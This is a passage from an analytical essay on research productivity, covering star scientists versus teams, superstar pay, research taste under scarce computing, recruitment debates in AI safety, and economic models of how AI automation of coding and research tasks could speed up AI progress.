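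Next, they removed each star from the data, let everyone else find new partners in the model, and calculated how much total value fell. They did the same for each star's team. Suppose a star and her team create 10 units of value together. Removing her would lower total value by 9 units, and removing the team would lower it by 4, because other teams could do the job almost as well. She then contributes between 6 and 9 units and the team between 1 and 4, so she clearly contributes more. If removing her lowers total value by 7 and removing the team lowers it by 6, her range is 4 to 7 and the team's is 3 to 6, so it isn't clear who contributes more.

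The star clearly contributed more in 14.3% of the 105 collaborations, and the team did in 9.5%. In the remaining three quarters, the ranges overlapped, so neither side clearly contributed more. Projects led by a star created 43% more value on average, but the star rarely dominated the most valuable ones. Those tended to be pairings in which neither side could easily find an equally good partner. When a star had to work with her second-best team, the joint value fell by about 34% if she was not the dominant partner and by 20% if she was.

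Overlapping ranges mean only that the method can't determine who contributed more, so they don't establish Mindruta and colleagues' conclusion that stars and teams contribute equally in most collaborations. The upper limit of the range averaged 9.6 for stars and 5.0 for their teams, so the stars may well have contributed more in many of the uncertain cases.

The value is also an estimate from the model, and nobody observed what happened when a star changed teams. Inventions in the top fifth by estimated value were more likely to get a license (48%, compared with 28% in the bottom fifth), but the correlation between estimated value and licensing was only 0.14. Scientists might also choose partners because they already know them, and in the model this would look like evidence that they work well together. Kremer's caution about why academics cluster applies here too.

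### How the results fit together

The studies appear to disagree partly because they measure different relationships. When an outstanding researcher leaves or dies, her coauthors become less productive, even if they work far away. Established colleagues in her department don't seem to lose much productivity, and people in her subfield who never worked with her may publish more.

The loss to coauthors supports complementarity between people only in the weak sense, and gives little information about whether the star was a bottleneck. A coauthor who wrote one paper with the star nine years ago could lose 8% of her total output whether or not their joint work needed the star's skills in fixed proportions. To estimate the elasticity of substitution, a study would need to follow the projects under way when the star died and see whether the remaining members could finish them. Ahmadpoor and Jones,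 who estimate that elasticity from citations, don't have this kind of evidence either. The pairings in the invention study also fit complementarity, but only if people chose their partners for the reasons assumed in the model.

Spillovers of ideas better explain why coauthors on similar topics suffer larger losses and why the decline starts slowly. The results for doctoral students also suggest that researchers pass on knowledge or judgement, which can happen without any joint project. Spillovers make an outstanding researcher worth more than her own papers, so a laboratory that counts only those papers will undervalue her. Spillovers are not evidence of superlinear returns, however, because none of these studies measures skill separately.

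Waldinger's result for departments supports neither explanation, at least for established scientists who only share a building. The arrival of outsiders after a star's death implies an opposite effect, in which the star's presence discourages some research that others would have done. A laboratory and a funder could therefore value the same person differently. The laboratory benefits from what she teaches its staff, while the funder also has to consider which researchers and approaches she keeps out of the field.

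### How far this applies to alignment

None of these studies covers alignment researchers, and Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. The life sciences have a large workforce spread over many small, partly independent subfields, so plenty of qualified outsiders are available when a leading figure dies. Alignment is much smaller, so if it lost a leading researcher, many of the people able to take over would have to come from the rest of machine learning. That might be good for alignment even if total research output stayed the same, since a move from capabilities research to alignment reduces only capabilities research.

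Access to equipment could also matter more. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin expect that in fields with expensive, specialized equipment, the effects of a star's death will depend on the institutions that control access to that equipment. Alignment experiments on the most capable models require the cooperation of the companies that own them. An outsider with a better idea may be unable to test it, whether or not a famous researcher discourages her. Companies can also keep findings secret, which would limit the spread of ideas to coauthors elsewhere.

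In the life sciences, the loss of a star took three or four years to show clearly in her coauthors' output. If gains take as long to appear, a safety team that reviews its hiring of an outstanding researcher after a year will see her own work but little of her effect on others. Alignment may move faster than biomedical research, which has long grant cycles, but nobody has measured how fast.

Waldinger's results for doctoral students may be the most relevant to a young field, because newcomers to alignment, like those students, are likely to lack an established network. If they learn as much from strong supervisors as the mathematics students did, an outstanding researcher might do more good by supervising a few of them than by working next to experienced colleagues. This is a large extrapolation from German mathematics in the 1930s. Assigning newcomers to supervisors at random and comparing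 their work a few years later would give a much better answer.

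## Whether many good researchers can replace one excellent one

A laboratory that can't hire an outstanding researcher needs to know whether several good ones would get the same results. A large gap in pay can come from a small gap in ability, so the fact that AI companies pay a few people far more than everyone else is not strong evidence that several good researchers would fall short.

### Why a slight edge can be worth a fortune

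The economist Sherwin Rosen explained the mechanism in 1981, using performers as his main example. Someone who goes to a concert gives up an evening as well as the price of the ticket. Suppose a listener values her evening at $60 and music at $10 per unit of quality. A singer of quality 10 gives her $100 worth of music, so she will pay up to $40 for the ticket. She will pay up to $50 to hear a singer of quality 11, who is 10% better but can charge 25% more. She wouldn't go to hear a singer of quality 5 even for free, and hearing two such singers would take two evenings.

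The better singer also gains more from finding a larger audience. If each extra listener is harder to reach than the last, so that the best audience size rises in proportion to the ticket price, a singer who can charge 25% more also sells 25% more tickets and takes in 56% more money. Recordings make it almost free to reach another listener, so she can take most of the market.

Epoch AI uses the superstar effect to explain pay in AI research. Pay is more unequal in jobs with wide reach. Among American actors, someone at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median, compared with 1.4 times among truck drivers. Epoch estimates that pay in AI research runs from around $50,000 a year for a postdoc to more than $30 million for a superstar. Both figures are rough, and the one for superstars comes from news reports.

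In Epoch's version of the ten-slot laboratory, a superstar learns something from three of the ten experiments, while every "merely very good" researcher learns from the same two. A company that already has one very good researcher would therefore pay almost nothing for another, but up to the full value of the extra insight for the superstar. She could earn a hundred times as much while finding only one and a half times as many insights. A second superstar would add nothing either, so a superstar's pay also depends on how rare superstars are.

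Epoch mentions other factors that raise top researchers' pay. These researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, many of them manage teams, and companies in a race will pay a lot for a slightly better chance of winning. Epoch notes that the size of the real quality gap matters for forecasts of AI progress because, unless the gap is large, an AI system that matched a top researcher wouldn't speed up research much more than one that matched an average researcher.

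### Research taste when computers are scarce

The example depends on the limit of ten experiments. Suppose a team has 100 proposals, ten of which would teach it something. With enough computers to run all 100, it finds all ten whoever is in charge. If it can run only ten, choosing at random finds one on average, and someone whose choices are right three times in ten finds three. Research taste is valuable here because experiments, like the listener's evenings, are limited.

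Small differences in research taste also matter more when computing time is scarce. Suppose each experiment uses $10 million of computing time. An experiment chosen by an average researcher is worth $11 million, and one chosen by an excellent researcher is worth $12 million. The excellent researcher's experiments are only 9% more valuable, but after subtracting the cost of computing, she contributes $2 million per experiment, twice as much as the average researcher.

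The way companies hire suggests that computing power is scarce. Engineers' salaries are small next to what the leading companies spend on computers, so if engineering time were holding back research, the companies could hire many more mid-level engineers. But large teams are hard to coordinate, which would discourage this hiring even if computing power were plentiful.

A group could still make up for weaker taste by pooling its judgement. Suppose an excellent researcher rates proposals with an error variance of 1 and an average researcher with an error variance of 4. If average researchers make independent errors, the mean of four ratings has an error variance of 1, so four of them choose as well as she does. But people who trained together and read the same papers share some of their errors. If half of each person's error variance is common to the whole group, the mean of n ratings has an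 error variance of 2 + 2/n, which never falls below 2, so no number of average researchers would match her. Epoch's example is the extreme case, in which all the very good researchers make the same choices. The overlap in researchers' errors is therefore at least as important as the quality of each researcher, and it may be easier to measure. A laboratory could measure it by asking staff to rank the same proposals separately before running any of them.

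Some alignment research needs much less computing power than work on frontier models. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median estimates were that ten times as much computing power would make them only 1.18 times as fast, and that a tenth as much would leave them at 60% of their current speed. Six people can't represent a field, but if their answers are typical, scarce computing power is a weaker reason to value taste in alignment than in capabilities research. The scarcer resource could be the time of people who can judge fuzzy work, since proposals compete for their attention just as experiments compete for computers.

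### How forecasters estimate the gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how quickly AI systems might automate AI research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed four times as fast. They attribute a factor of 3.25 to better choice of experiments, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for everything else.

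Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated how much adding researchers would speed up progress. In their scenario, AI systems have already made every researcher 30 times faster, so computing power is the main limit. They think that giving the company 30 times as many researchers would then make progress about three times faster, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6. The extra people could design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and work on subjects that need few costly experiments, such as theory and interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally).

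Together, these two estimates give a rough idea of how many median researchers it would take to match the best ones. If progress rises as a fixed power of headcount, a 30-fold increase in headcount that triples progress implies a power of about 0.32. A company of median researchers would then need about 38 times as many people to match the 3.25-fold advantage in choosing experiments, and about 290 times as many to match the full 6.25-fold advantage. Companies today have more computing power per unit of work than the imagined company, so extra people should help them more than these figures imply.

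The evidence for these figures is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their forecast relies substantially on intuition. Besides the survey, they base their view of the gap on conversations with researchers and on differences in salary. Salaries are weak evidence if Rosen's mechanism is at work. The survey question also compares whole companies. A company where everyone is excellent might be 6.25 times faster because each person contributes more, or because its few best people choose better experiments for everyone. In the second case, hiring one excellent person would bring most of the gain.

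The group's later model has the same gap. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) multiplies research taste by the rate at which a company can run experiments. Taste follows a lognormal distribution in which a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, so the logarithm of taste has a standard deviation of 0.42. Sinatra and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 0.46 for the logarithm of physicists' Q, which puts a physicist at the 99.9th percentile at about 4.1 times the median. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but Q measures citations rather than choice of experiments, and the model's developers warn that only some of its parameters rest on data.

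In the model, a company's overall taste is the arithmetic mean of its researchers' taste, so if a company of 1,000 replaces one median researcher with one at the 99.9th percentile, its overall taste rises by only about 0.25%. If that researcher chose everyone's experiments, it would rise about 3.4-fold. The real effect is presumably between these figures, since a research leader influences many projects without controlling them all. The survey doesn't show where in that range it falls, because no question covered how much one excellent researcher improves a company of ordinary ones.

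### Whether alignment researchers stack

Adding people may also fail to speed up research because each line of work takes a certain amount of time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2023 that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". If they did, quadrupling the number of highly skilled researchers would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person with enough vision to open a promising direction pursues it without speeding up anyone else's. He gave Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano as examples of researchers whose programmes did not help each other. He thought assistants might make such a person about twice as fast, but not much more.

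In his model, each vision needs, say, 30 years of serial time, meaning calendar time that extra people can't shorten. Four visionaries would then pursue four different projects that each take 30 years, and none would finish in time if dangerous AI systems arrive in ten.

One reply is that the conclusion depends on every vision taking exactly 30 years. If the time is random with a mean of 30 years, some efforts will finish early, and the field needs only one success. Suppose each effort has the same chance of succeeding in any given year, however long it has already run. Then the first success among n independent efforts comes after 30/n years on average. With four efforts, that is 7.5 years, the same as if they had combined their work on one vision with no loss.

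But the assumption of a constant chance means that nineteen years of work bring a project no closer to success, which is a strange description of research. A more plausible model has a fixed minimum of 10 years, to develop the ideas and train people in them, plus a random period with a mean of 20. The first of four efforts then succeeds after 10 + 20/4 = 15 years on average, and no number of efforts brings the time below 10. Alternatively, a vision might need three breakthroughs in sequence, each taking a random time with a mean of 10 years. Here is the average number of years until the first success under each model:

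| How long one vision takes | One effort | Four efforts | Sixteen efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 years plus a random 20 | 30 | 15 | 11.3 |
| Three breakthroughs of a random 10 years each | 30 | 14.7 | 8.0 |
| A random 30 years, constant chance | 30 | 7.5 | 1.9 |

In the two middle rows, four efforts roughly halve the time. Going from four to sixteen efforts nearly halves it again if a vision needs three breakthroughs, but cuts it by only a quarter if there is a fixed minimum time. So more visionaries are useful even if they never help each other, and the first few add the most.

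The chance of meeting a deadline can matter more than the average time to success. If the deadline is ten years away and each effort has a constant chance of success per year, one effort has a 28% chance of succeeding in time and four have a 74% chance. If the work instead has a fixed minimum of ten years, the chance is zero for any number of efforts. Only shortening that minimum would help, for example with a faster researcher or better tools. The argument for one excellent researcher over many good ones is strongest in this case, provided that her ability makes her faster and not just more likely to succeed.

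All these calculations assume that the efforts are independent. If the same undiscovered obstacle would defeat every vision, pursuing sixteen gives no better chance of success than pursuing one.

Soares's observation is his impression of a small number of people, and it follows partly from how he defines a visionary. Someone who joins an existing programme and advances it doesn't count, because she isn't pushing in a new direction. Interpretability is a possible counterexample, since large teams at several organisations now extend methods that a few people began. Soares could reply that this work is incremental and does not solve the hardest part of alignment. The disagreement would then be about which research matters, and counting who collaborates with whom can't resolve it.

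### The best of many attempts

When a field needs only one success or one excellent idea, its result depends on the best attempt, not the total. How much more attempts improve the best one depends on how widely their quality varies. The table shows the median quality of the best of n attempts when the median for a single attempt is 10. In the thin-tailed row, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. In the heavy-tailed row, it follows a lognormal distribution with the spread that Sinatra and colleagues estimated for luck in physics papers.

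| Distribution of quality | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin-tailed | 10 | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| Heavy-tailed | 10 | 42 | 107 | 218 |

A hundred attempts improve the best result by about half if the distribution of results has a thin tail, and multiply it by more than ten if the tail is heavy.

Now suppose an excellent researcher's attempts are twice as good, so that one of hers typically scores 20. Matching a single attempt of hers would take about 2.4 million average attempts with the thin tail, but only two or three with the heavy tail. People often cite the heavy tail of research results as a reason to hire a few exceptional researchers, but it supports that conclusion only if it comes from lasting differences between researchers. If it comes from luck that differs between attempts, it favors hiring more researchers. Sinatra and colleagues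 attributed about 18% of the variation between physics papers to the author's Q and the rest to luck.

An excellent researcher's advantage grows when everyone makes many attempts. If each researcher makes ten, it takes about 52 attempts by average researchers, or about five people, to match the excellent researcher's best attempt. The advantage also grows when computers are scarce, because a company with computers for only ten experiments can't run 52, however many people it employs.

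Somebody also has to recognize the best attempt. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark to pick the best of roughly 150 attempts by the agents in their alignment experiments. The gain from many attempts is smaller when researchers must rely on judgement. If an assessor's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of true quality, the attempt she picks from a hundred typically scores about 33, while the best scores about 107. Many good researchers can therefore replace an excellent one most easily in work that is easy to check, since making many attempts at other work increases the need for people who can judge it.

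Duplicated attempts also lower the gain. Suppose 100 researchers each choose at random from the same 20 ideas. They will try nearly all of them, but the best of 20 heavy-tailed ideas typically scores 58, not 107. If only 20 researchers choose at random, they will try about 13 of the ideas. In the apple-picking model of AI research, which Epoch mentions, returns to adding researchers of the same quality fall sharply for a similar reason. A laboratory can reduce this duplication by assigning people to different ideas, but independent groups that publish late or keep their work secret cannot easily do so.

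In 2020, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb reported that maintaining the usual doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. Duplicated work could explain part of the increase. If useful effort rises only with the 0.75 power of the number of researchers, 18 times as many researchers supply about 8.7 times as much useful effort. Research productivity would then have fallen by a factor of about nine instead of 18. The AI Futures model assumes a larger penalty for programmers, whose combined output rises with the square root of their number, so four times as many do twice as much.

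Bloom and his co-authors counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so somebody paid three times that wage counts as three researchers. This is a sensible way to combine people of different ability if pay is proportional to what they contribute, but Rosen's mechanism suggests that it overstates the contribution of the best paid. The figures also measure total effort, so they can't show whether a few better people would have done more than a larger number of ordinary ones.

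### The dispute over recruiting

People trying to expand the field of AI safety disagree about whom to recruit. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has moved from favoring broad outreach to targeting the very best people. He used to think that people who worried about advanced AI early on, and successful founders such as Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, had been lucky. He now believes that some people are skilled enough to keep succeeding. He thinks that the best thinkers in AI safety are still disproportionately those who arrived early, and that people who need a softened message or social proof before joining will seldom think clearly about the subject. In his view, high-quality thinking is what the field lacks most.

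Ngo concedes he needed a lot of social proof himself. He says he was lucky to meet enough world-class people to change how he thinks, and that this would be hard to reproduce. His career counts somewhat against his rule, since outreach aimed only at people who need no encouragement might have missed him.

The early arrivals are also weaker evidence of talent than they seem. People who entered the small field first had the easiest discoveries to make and the most time to build a reputation. Some also joined through friends. One participant in the discussion said that about a dozen people who attended his college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, many more than from other colleges at the same university. They more likely influenced each other than all reached the same conclusion independently.

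Other evidence supports Ngo's pessimism about broad recruiting. An organiser who ran about eight retreats for around 60 people in 2022 and 2023 got to know the views of at least half of them, and judged that only two understood the main concepts of alignment well enough to avoid research plans that were certain to fail. But he favored explaining the problem widely, because choosing the best people is expensive and error-prone, and some very good ones may never hear about the problem otherwise. Researchers who disagree with him about what makes alignment hard would presumably have passed different people.

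Critics of the search for "genius" argue that nobody can define it or reliably identify it. Interviewers may mistake nerves or an unfamiliar way of speaking for a lack of ability, and they may favor graduates of prestigious universities. Studies of stereotypes find that people associate brilliance with men more than with women. The critics add that most discoveries build on many smaller contributions, some of them mistaken. For example, Niels Bohr's model of the atom built on earlier physicists' failed models. Alignment needs skilled engineers as well as theorists, and people who collaborate well and give up on an idea when the evidence goes against it.

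These are good reasons to distrust interviews, but ability can be unequal and important even if interviewers are bad at judging it. When a reader asked for examples of valuable safety research by people who were far from geniuses, the reply was that any such list would be subjective. Ngo's side doesn't offer a test of who counts as exceptional either.

Suppose a programme chooses ten people from 1,000 applicants whose research taste varies as much as in the AI Futures model. If it could measure taste perfectly, the ten would average 2.9 times the taste of the average applicant. If its assessments had a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of taste, they would average 1.7 times. The ten places would then be worth about 17 given to applicants at random, as long as the value of researchers adds up. Selecting people this way is worthwhile, but a programme that had the money to train 30 people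 instead of ten might do better by accepting more applicants.

Whether many good researchers can replace one excellent one depends on the work. Supporters of broader recruiting emphasize research that is easy to verify, where a larger group can produce many results and keep the good ones. Some hope this research will make it safe to use AI systems for more conceptual work later. Ngo's case is strongest where the field needs new ideas that few people can produce or evaluate. The thousandth recruit will also probably add less than the average one, because earlier recruits will have taken the most promising problems. Dividing the field's total value by its headcount would therefore overstate what another person adds.

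Some of Ngo's supporters say that the researchers they most respect needed no outreach, and that publishing excellent work online attracts the right people by itself. But their examples include only people who found the field, not equally able people who never came across that work, or who read it at nineteen and concluded that plenty of smarter people must already be working on the problem.

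## What partly automated AI research shows about bottlenecks

AI systems can do some kinds of research work in almost unlimited amounts but do other kinds badly, so when AI makes one task much faster, the rise in total output shows how much the remaining tasks hold research back. Most attempts to use this test have been in AI capabilities research and commercial software, where code is much easier to count than results.

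### What a faster task reveals

Suppose a project takes ten hours, four of them coding, and AI makes coding eight times faster. If every project needs a fixed amount of code, coding now takes half an hour and the whole project takes 6.5 hours, so the researcher finishes about 1.5 times as many projects. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.7 times.

She gains more if extra code can partly replace the other work. For example, she might run five versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. If σ is 1, she keeps spending 40% of her time on coding, writes eight times as much code, and produces about 2.3 times (8^0.4) as much research.

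In general, if coding used to take a share β of her time and becomes g times faster, her output rises by a factor of

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

as long as she divides her time to get the most research done. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches g^β. With β at 0.4 and g at 8, it gives these results:

| σ | Code written | Time spent coding | Research output | Research output if coding were instant |
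|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.5 times | 8% | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 3.8 times | 19% | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 40% | 2.3 times | no limit |
| 2 | 17 times | 84% | 3.8 times | no limit |

The time column may be the most useful, because it is easier to find out how people spend their time than how much research they produce. If coding becomes faster and people spend a smaller share of their time on it, σ is below 1. This inference fails if they code for other reasons, such as enjoying it, or if AI has sped up their other tasks just as much.

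Small speed-ups provide very little evidence about σ. When AI made coding twice as fast, this researcher's output would have risen by 25% with fixed proportions and by 32% with σ at 1, and no available measure of research could detect the difference. With a hundredfold speed-up, output would be 1.7 times its original level with fixed proportions and 6.3 times with σ at 1.

### What the growth models assume

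Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same reasoning to whole research budgets. He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and assumes that a laboratory spends its money where it is most productive. In his main examples, σ is 0.5.

About a third of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at everything this third pays for, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But the third also covers buildings, materials and microscopes. If AI became infinitely good at only half of what the third pays for, progress would be 44% faster.

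Taking over more of the human tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely capable AI also did a quarter of the tasks that people do now, progress would be four times as fast, and if it did 90% of them, 225 times. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over more than half of the human tasks, however capable it is. Past that point, the more tasks AI takes over, the less productive it needs to be. With 60% of the human tasks automated, machines would need to become about 100 times as productive, and with 80% automated, about ten times.

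These numbers depend heavily on σ, and Jones's evidence for 0.5 is indirect. Part of it comes from his study with Ahmadpoor of research teams' citations, which measures how far a strong coauthor makes up for a weak one. That may differ a lot from how far extra code makes up for a shortage of experimental designs. With that study's median σ for papers alone (0.40), the 2.25 falls to about 2.

Jones also cites Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that gives the speed of a whole system as the harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. The law assumes that every job needs the parts in fixed proportions. If a third of the work becomes instant, the law gives a speed-up of 1.5, as does his formula when σ is 0. The comparison therefore supports a stronger bottleneck than the one in his examples.

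Jones's most intuitive evidence comes from history. In a minute, a computer can invert a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that pace. This suggests that tasks are complementary, but we would see the same pattern if calculation had been only a small share of economists' work. If a task took 1% of their time and became a billion times faster, their output would rise by only 23% even with σ at 1. The argument therefore needs an estimate of how much calculation mattered before computers, which is hard to measure because economists avoided questions that required too much of it.

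Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the whole economy. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. Because σ between tasks is below 1, the tasks left to people, who improve slowly, hold growth back. Bazzichi and colleagues contrast this with a 2026 model by Davidson and others, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

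*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes that condition precise for AI research. The standard growth model adds up researchers in units of efficiency, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible and instead models research as a set of complementary tasks.

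In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, written α, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. With L human researchers and unlimited computing power, research output can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

If AI does 90% of the tasks, this ceiling is 10 times the output of the human researchers alone when σ is 0, 100 times when σ is 0.5, and about 370 times when σ is 0.61. More efficient AI moves output towards the ceiling, while more capable AI raises it. Without more people or computers, progress accelerates only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough.

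Tadepalli uses 0.61 as his main value of σ, with a range from 0 to 0.83. He takes it from GATE, the model of AI automation by Epoch AI and others, and notes that similar growth models use 0.5 to 0.67. Those figures are based on how easily machines replace workers across the whole economy, so their agreement is not independent evidence about research.

The uncertainty about σ hardly affects his conclusion. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations, and knowing σ exactly would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether it occurs. He estimates that each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling by 3.45 doublings, and at least one is needed. Setting σ to 0 lowers the 3.45 to about 1.35, which is still enough. Efficiency is closer to the threshold, at 1.07.

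σ matters so little because Tadepalli estimates that automation spreads very rapidly. He infers this from the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete, assuming that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. But the tasks that are hard to automate may not be the long ones. Choosing a research direction, for example, may take an afternoon but depend on years of experience. If such tasks take much longer to automate than he assumes, σ would matter a great deal.

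### Researchers and computing power

Bottlenecks can also come from outside the researchers' own work. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that experiments use. If researchers and computers are strict complements, automating every human task would speed up progress only as far as the available computing power allows.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this second σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of a formula that measure computing power differently. The first uses all of a company's research computing power, and it implies that computing power and researchers are substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments the company could run at the scale of the largest current models, and it implies that research needs computing power and researchers in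 nearly fixed proportions.

This choice can reverse the answer. Suppose the price of computing falls by half relative to researchers' pay, and a company responds by buying four times as much computing per researcher. That implies a σ of 2. But if a frontier model now needs four times as much computing as before, an experiment at that scale costs twice as much relative to pay, and the company runs the same number per researcher as before. Measured in experiments, the price has doubled and the ratio hasn't changed, so σ is 0.

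Which count is better depends on whether researchers can learn what they need to know about large models from small experiments. The data can't settle this, because they cover four companies for at most eleven years each, and Anthropic and DeepSeek did not exist for much of the period. Companies also changed their spending for reasons other than prices.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, treats both kinds of bottleneck as weak links in a loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links. For example, if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI capabilities by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of algorithmic progress by 1.2%, the loop's strength is 0.6. Progress accelerates by itself only if this figure, plus the direct effect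 of past discoveries on new ones, is above 1. A shortage of human judgement or computing power would weaken the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress as AI improved.

Cunningham and his eight co-authors estimate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest about 9% since coding agents appeared, and the figure has been rising. In a note on an earlier version of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, two of the co-authors call its calibration very loose. They also say the link from AI capabilities to algorithmic progress, which the automation test is meant to measure, is the least certain.

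### Eight times as much code

The best-known attempt to run the test inside an AI company is Thomas Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026). It uses a figure from *When AI builds itself*, a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa argues from this that coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what each researcher produces.

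Kwa, who works at METR, assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, that the new code is as useful per line as the old, and that AI doesn't help with anything else. With σ at 1, output then rises by the square root of 8, or 2.8 times. Other values of σ change this surprisingly little:

| σ | Coding speed-up needed to explain the extra code | Time now spent coding | Research output per person |
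|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If coding and other work are strong complements (σ = 0.3, for example), researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so producing eight times the code takes an enormous speed-up, which frees almost half of their day for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding as it gets faster, and a modest speed-up is enough. For small changes in σ around 1, the two effects cancel when code output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

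The same figure also gives a lower limit for σ. With fixed proportions (σ = 0), an eightfold rise is impossible, because the other half of the work would take as long as before and even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. Kwa thinks it reasonable to assume that coding is less than 23 times as fast as before and still takes more than 17% of contributors' time, which implies a σ of at least 0.5.

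The argument assumes that the extra code is useful. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by Kwa's middle guess of 1.83 would reduce it to 4.4. With that smaller rise, a version of his model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code gives an increase of 1.8 to 2.1 times per researcher. He also mentions code that people produce only because it has become easy to write, such as a program that draws a diagram of a project's tasks.

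Kwa's METR colleague Nate Rush thinks that wordy code and code of little value could together bring the real increase down to about 2.5 times. In Kwa's formulas, each researcher would then produce about 1.6 times as much if σ is 1 and 1.9 times as much if σ is 0.2, so the estimate of output depends fairly little on σ. With this smaller increase, the lower limit on σ would mostly disappear. At σ = 0.2, coding would be about 7.5 times as fast and would take up 17% of researchers' time, which is roughly what Kwa's criteria allow.

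Another weak point is the assumption that people divide their time sensibly. One reader of Kwa's post suggested starting from a low σ and concluding that people write too much code, rather than inferring a fairly high σ from how much they write. Merged code is easy to count, so contributors may write more of it to look productive. Kwa concedes that coding with AI may also be more fun. In METR's 2025 trial, developers misjudged their own speed, thinking AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

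Doubling each researcher's speed would not double a company's progress if progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed and the 0.45 power of computing power. Under this formula, making each researcher 2.8 times as fast with the same computing power makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that the effect was much less than a doubling, and said that the gains were mainly in engineering rather than research judgement.

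The estimates of σ for AI research are therefore hard to compare, because they concern different pairs of inputs and only two of them use data from AI companies:

| Estimate | Inputs | σ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Jones | Research tasks | About 0.5 | Citations of teams in many sciences |
| Tadepalli | AI research tasks | 0.61, range 0 to 0.83 | Taken from a model of the whole economy |
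| Whitfill and Wu | Researchers and computing power | Above 1, or close to 0 | Data on four AI companies |
| Kwa | Coding and other research work | At least 0.5 | Merged code at Anthropic |

### More code and few more products

Software development outside the AI companies offers a more direct comparison, because a released program is closer to a finished result than a merged line of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

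The larger rise in code than in releases does not by itself show that σ is low or that coding was never the bottleneck. With fixed proportions and sensible use of time, people would write only as much extra code as the extra releases needed, so both would rise by 30%. The gap means either that extra code adds some value without being essential, or that people write code they don't use. If σ is 1, for example, code rising to 2.8 times its earlier level and releases to 1.3 times theirs fits a job in which coding was about a quarter of the work. Estimating σ would also require data on how much time people spent coding before and after.

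Much of the extra activity seems to be worth little. A developer who replied to Kwa's post wrote that his team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before, so the shortage is of good ideas. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that pass the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) documents faster growth in new public software packages since coding agents appeared, but cautions that these counts don't show how much more usable software exists or whether the agents caused the increase.

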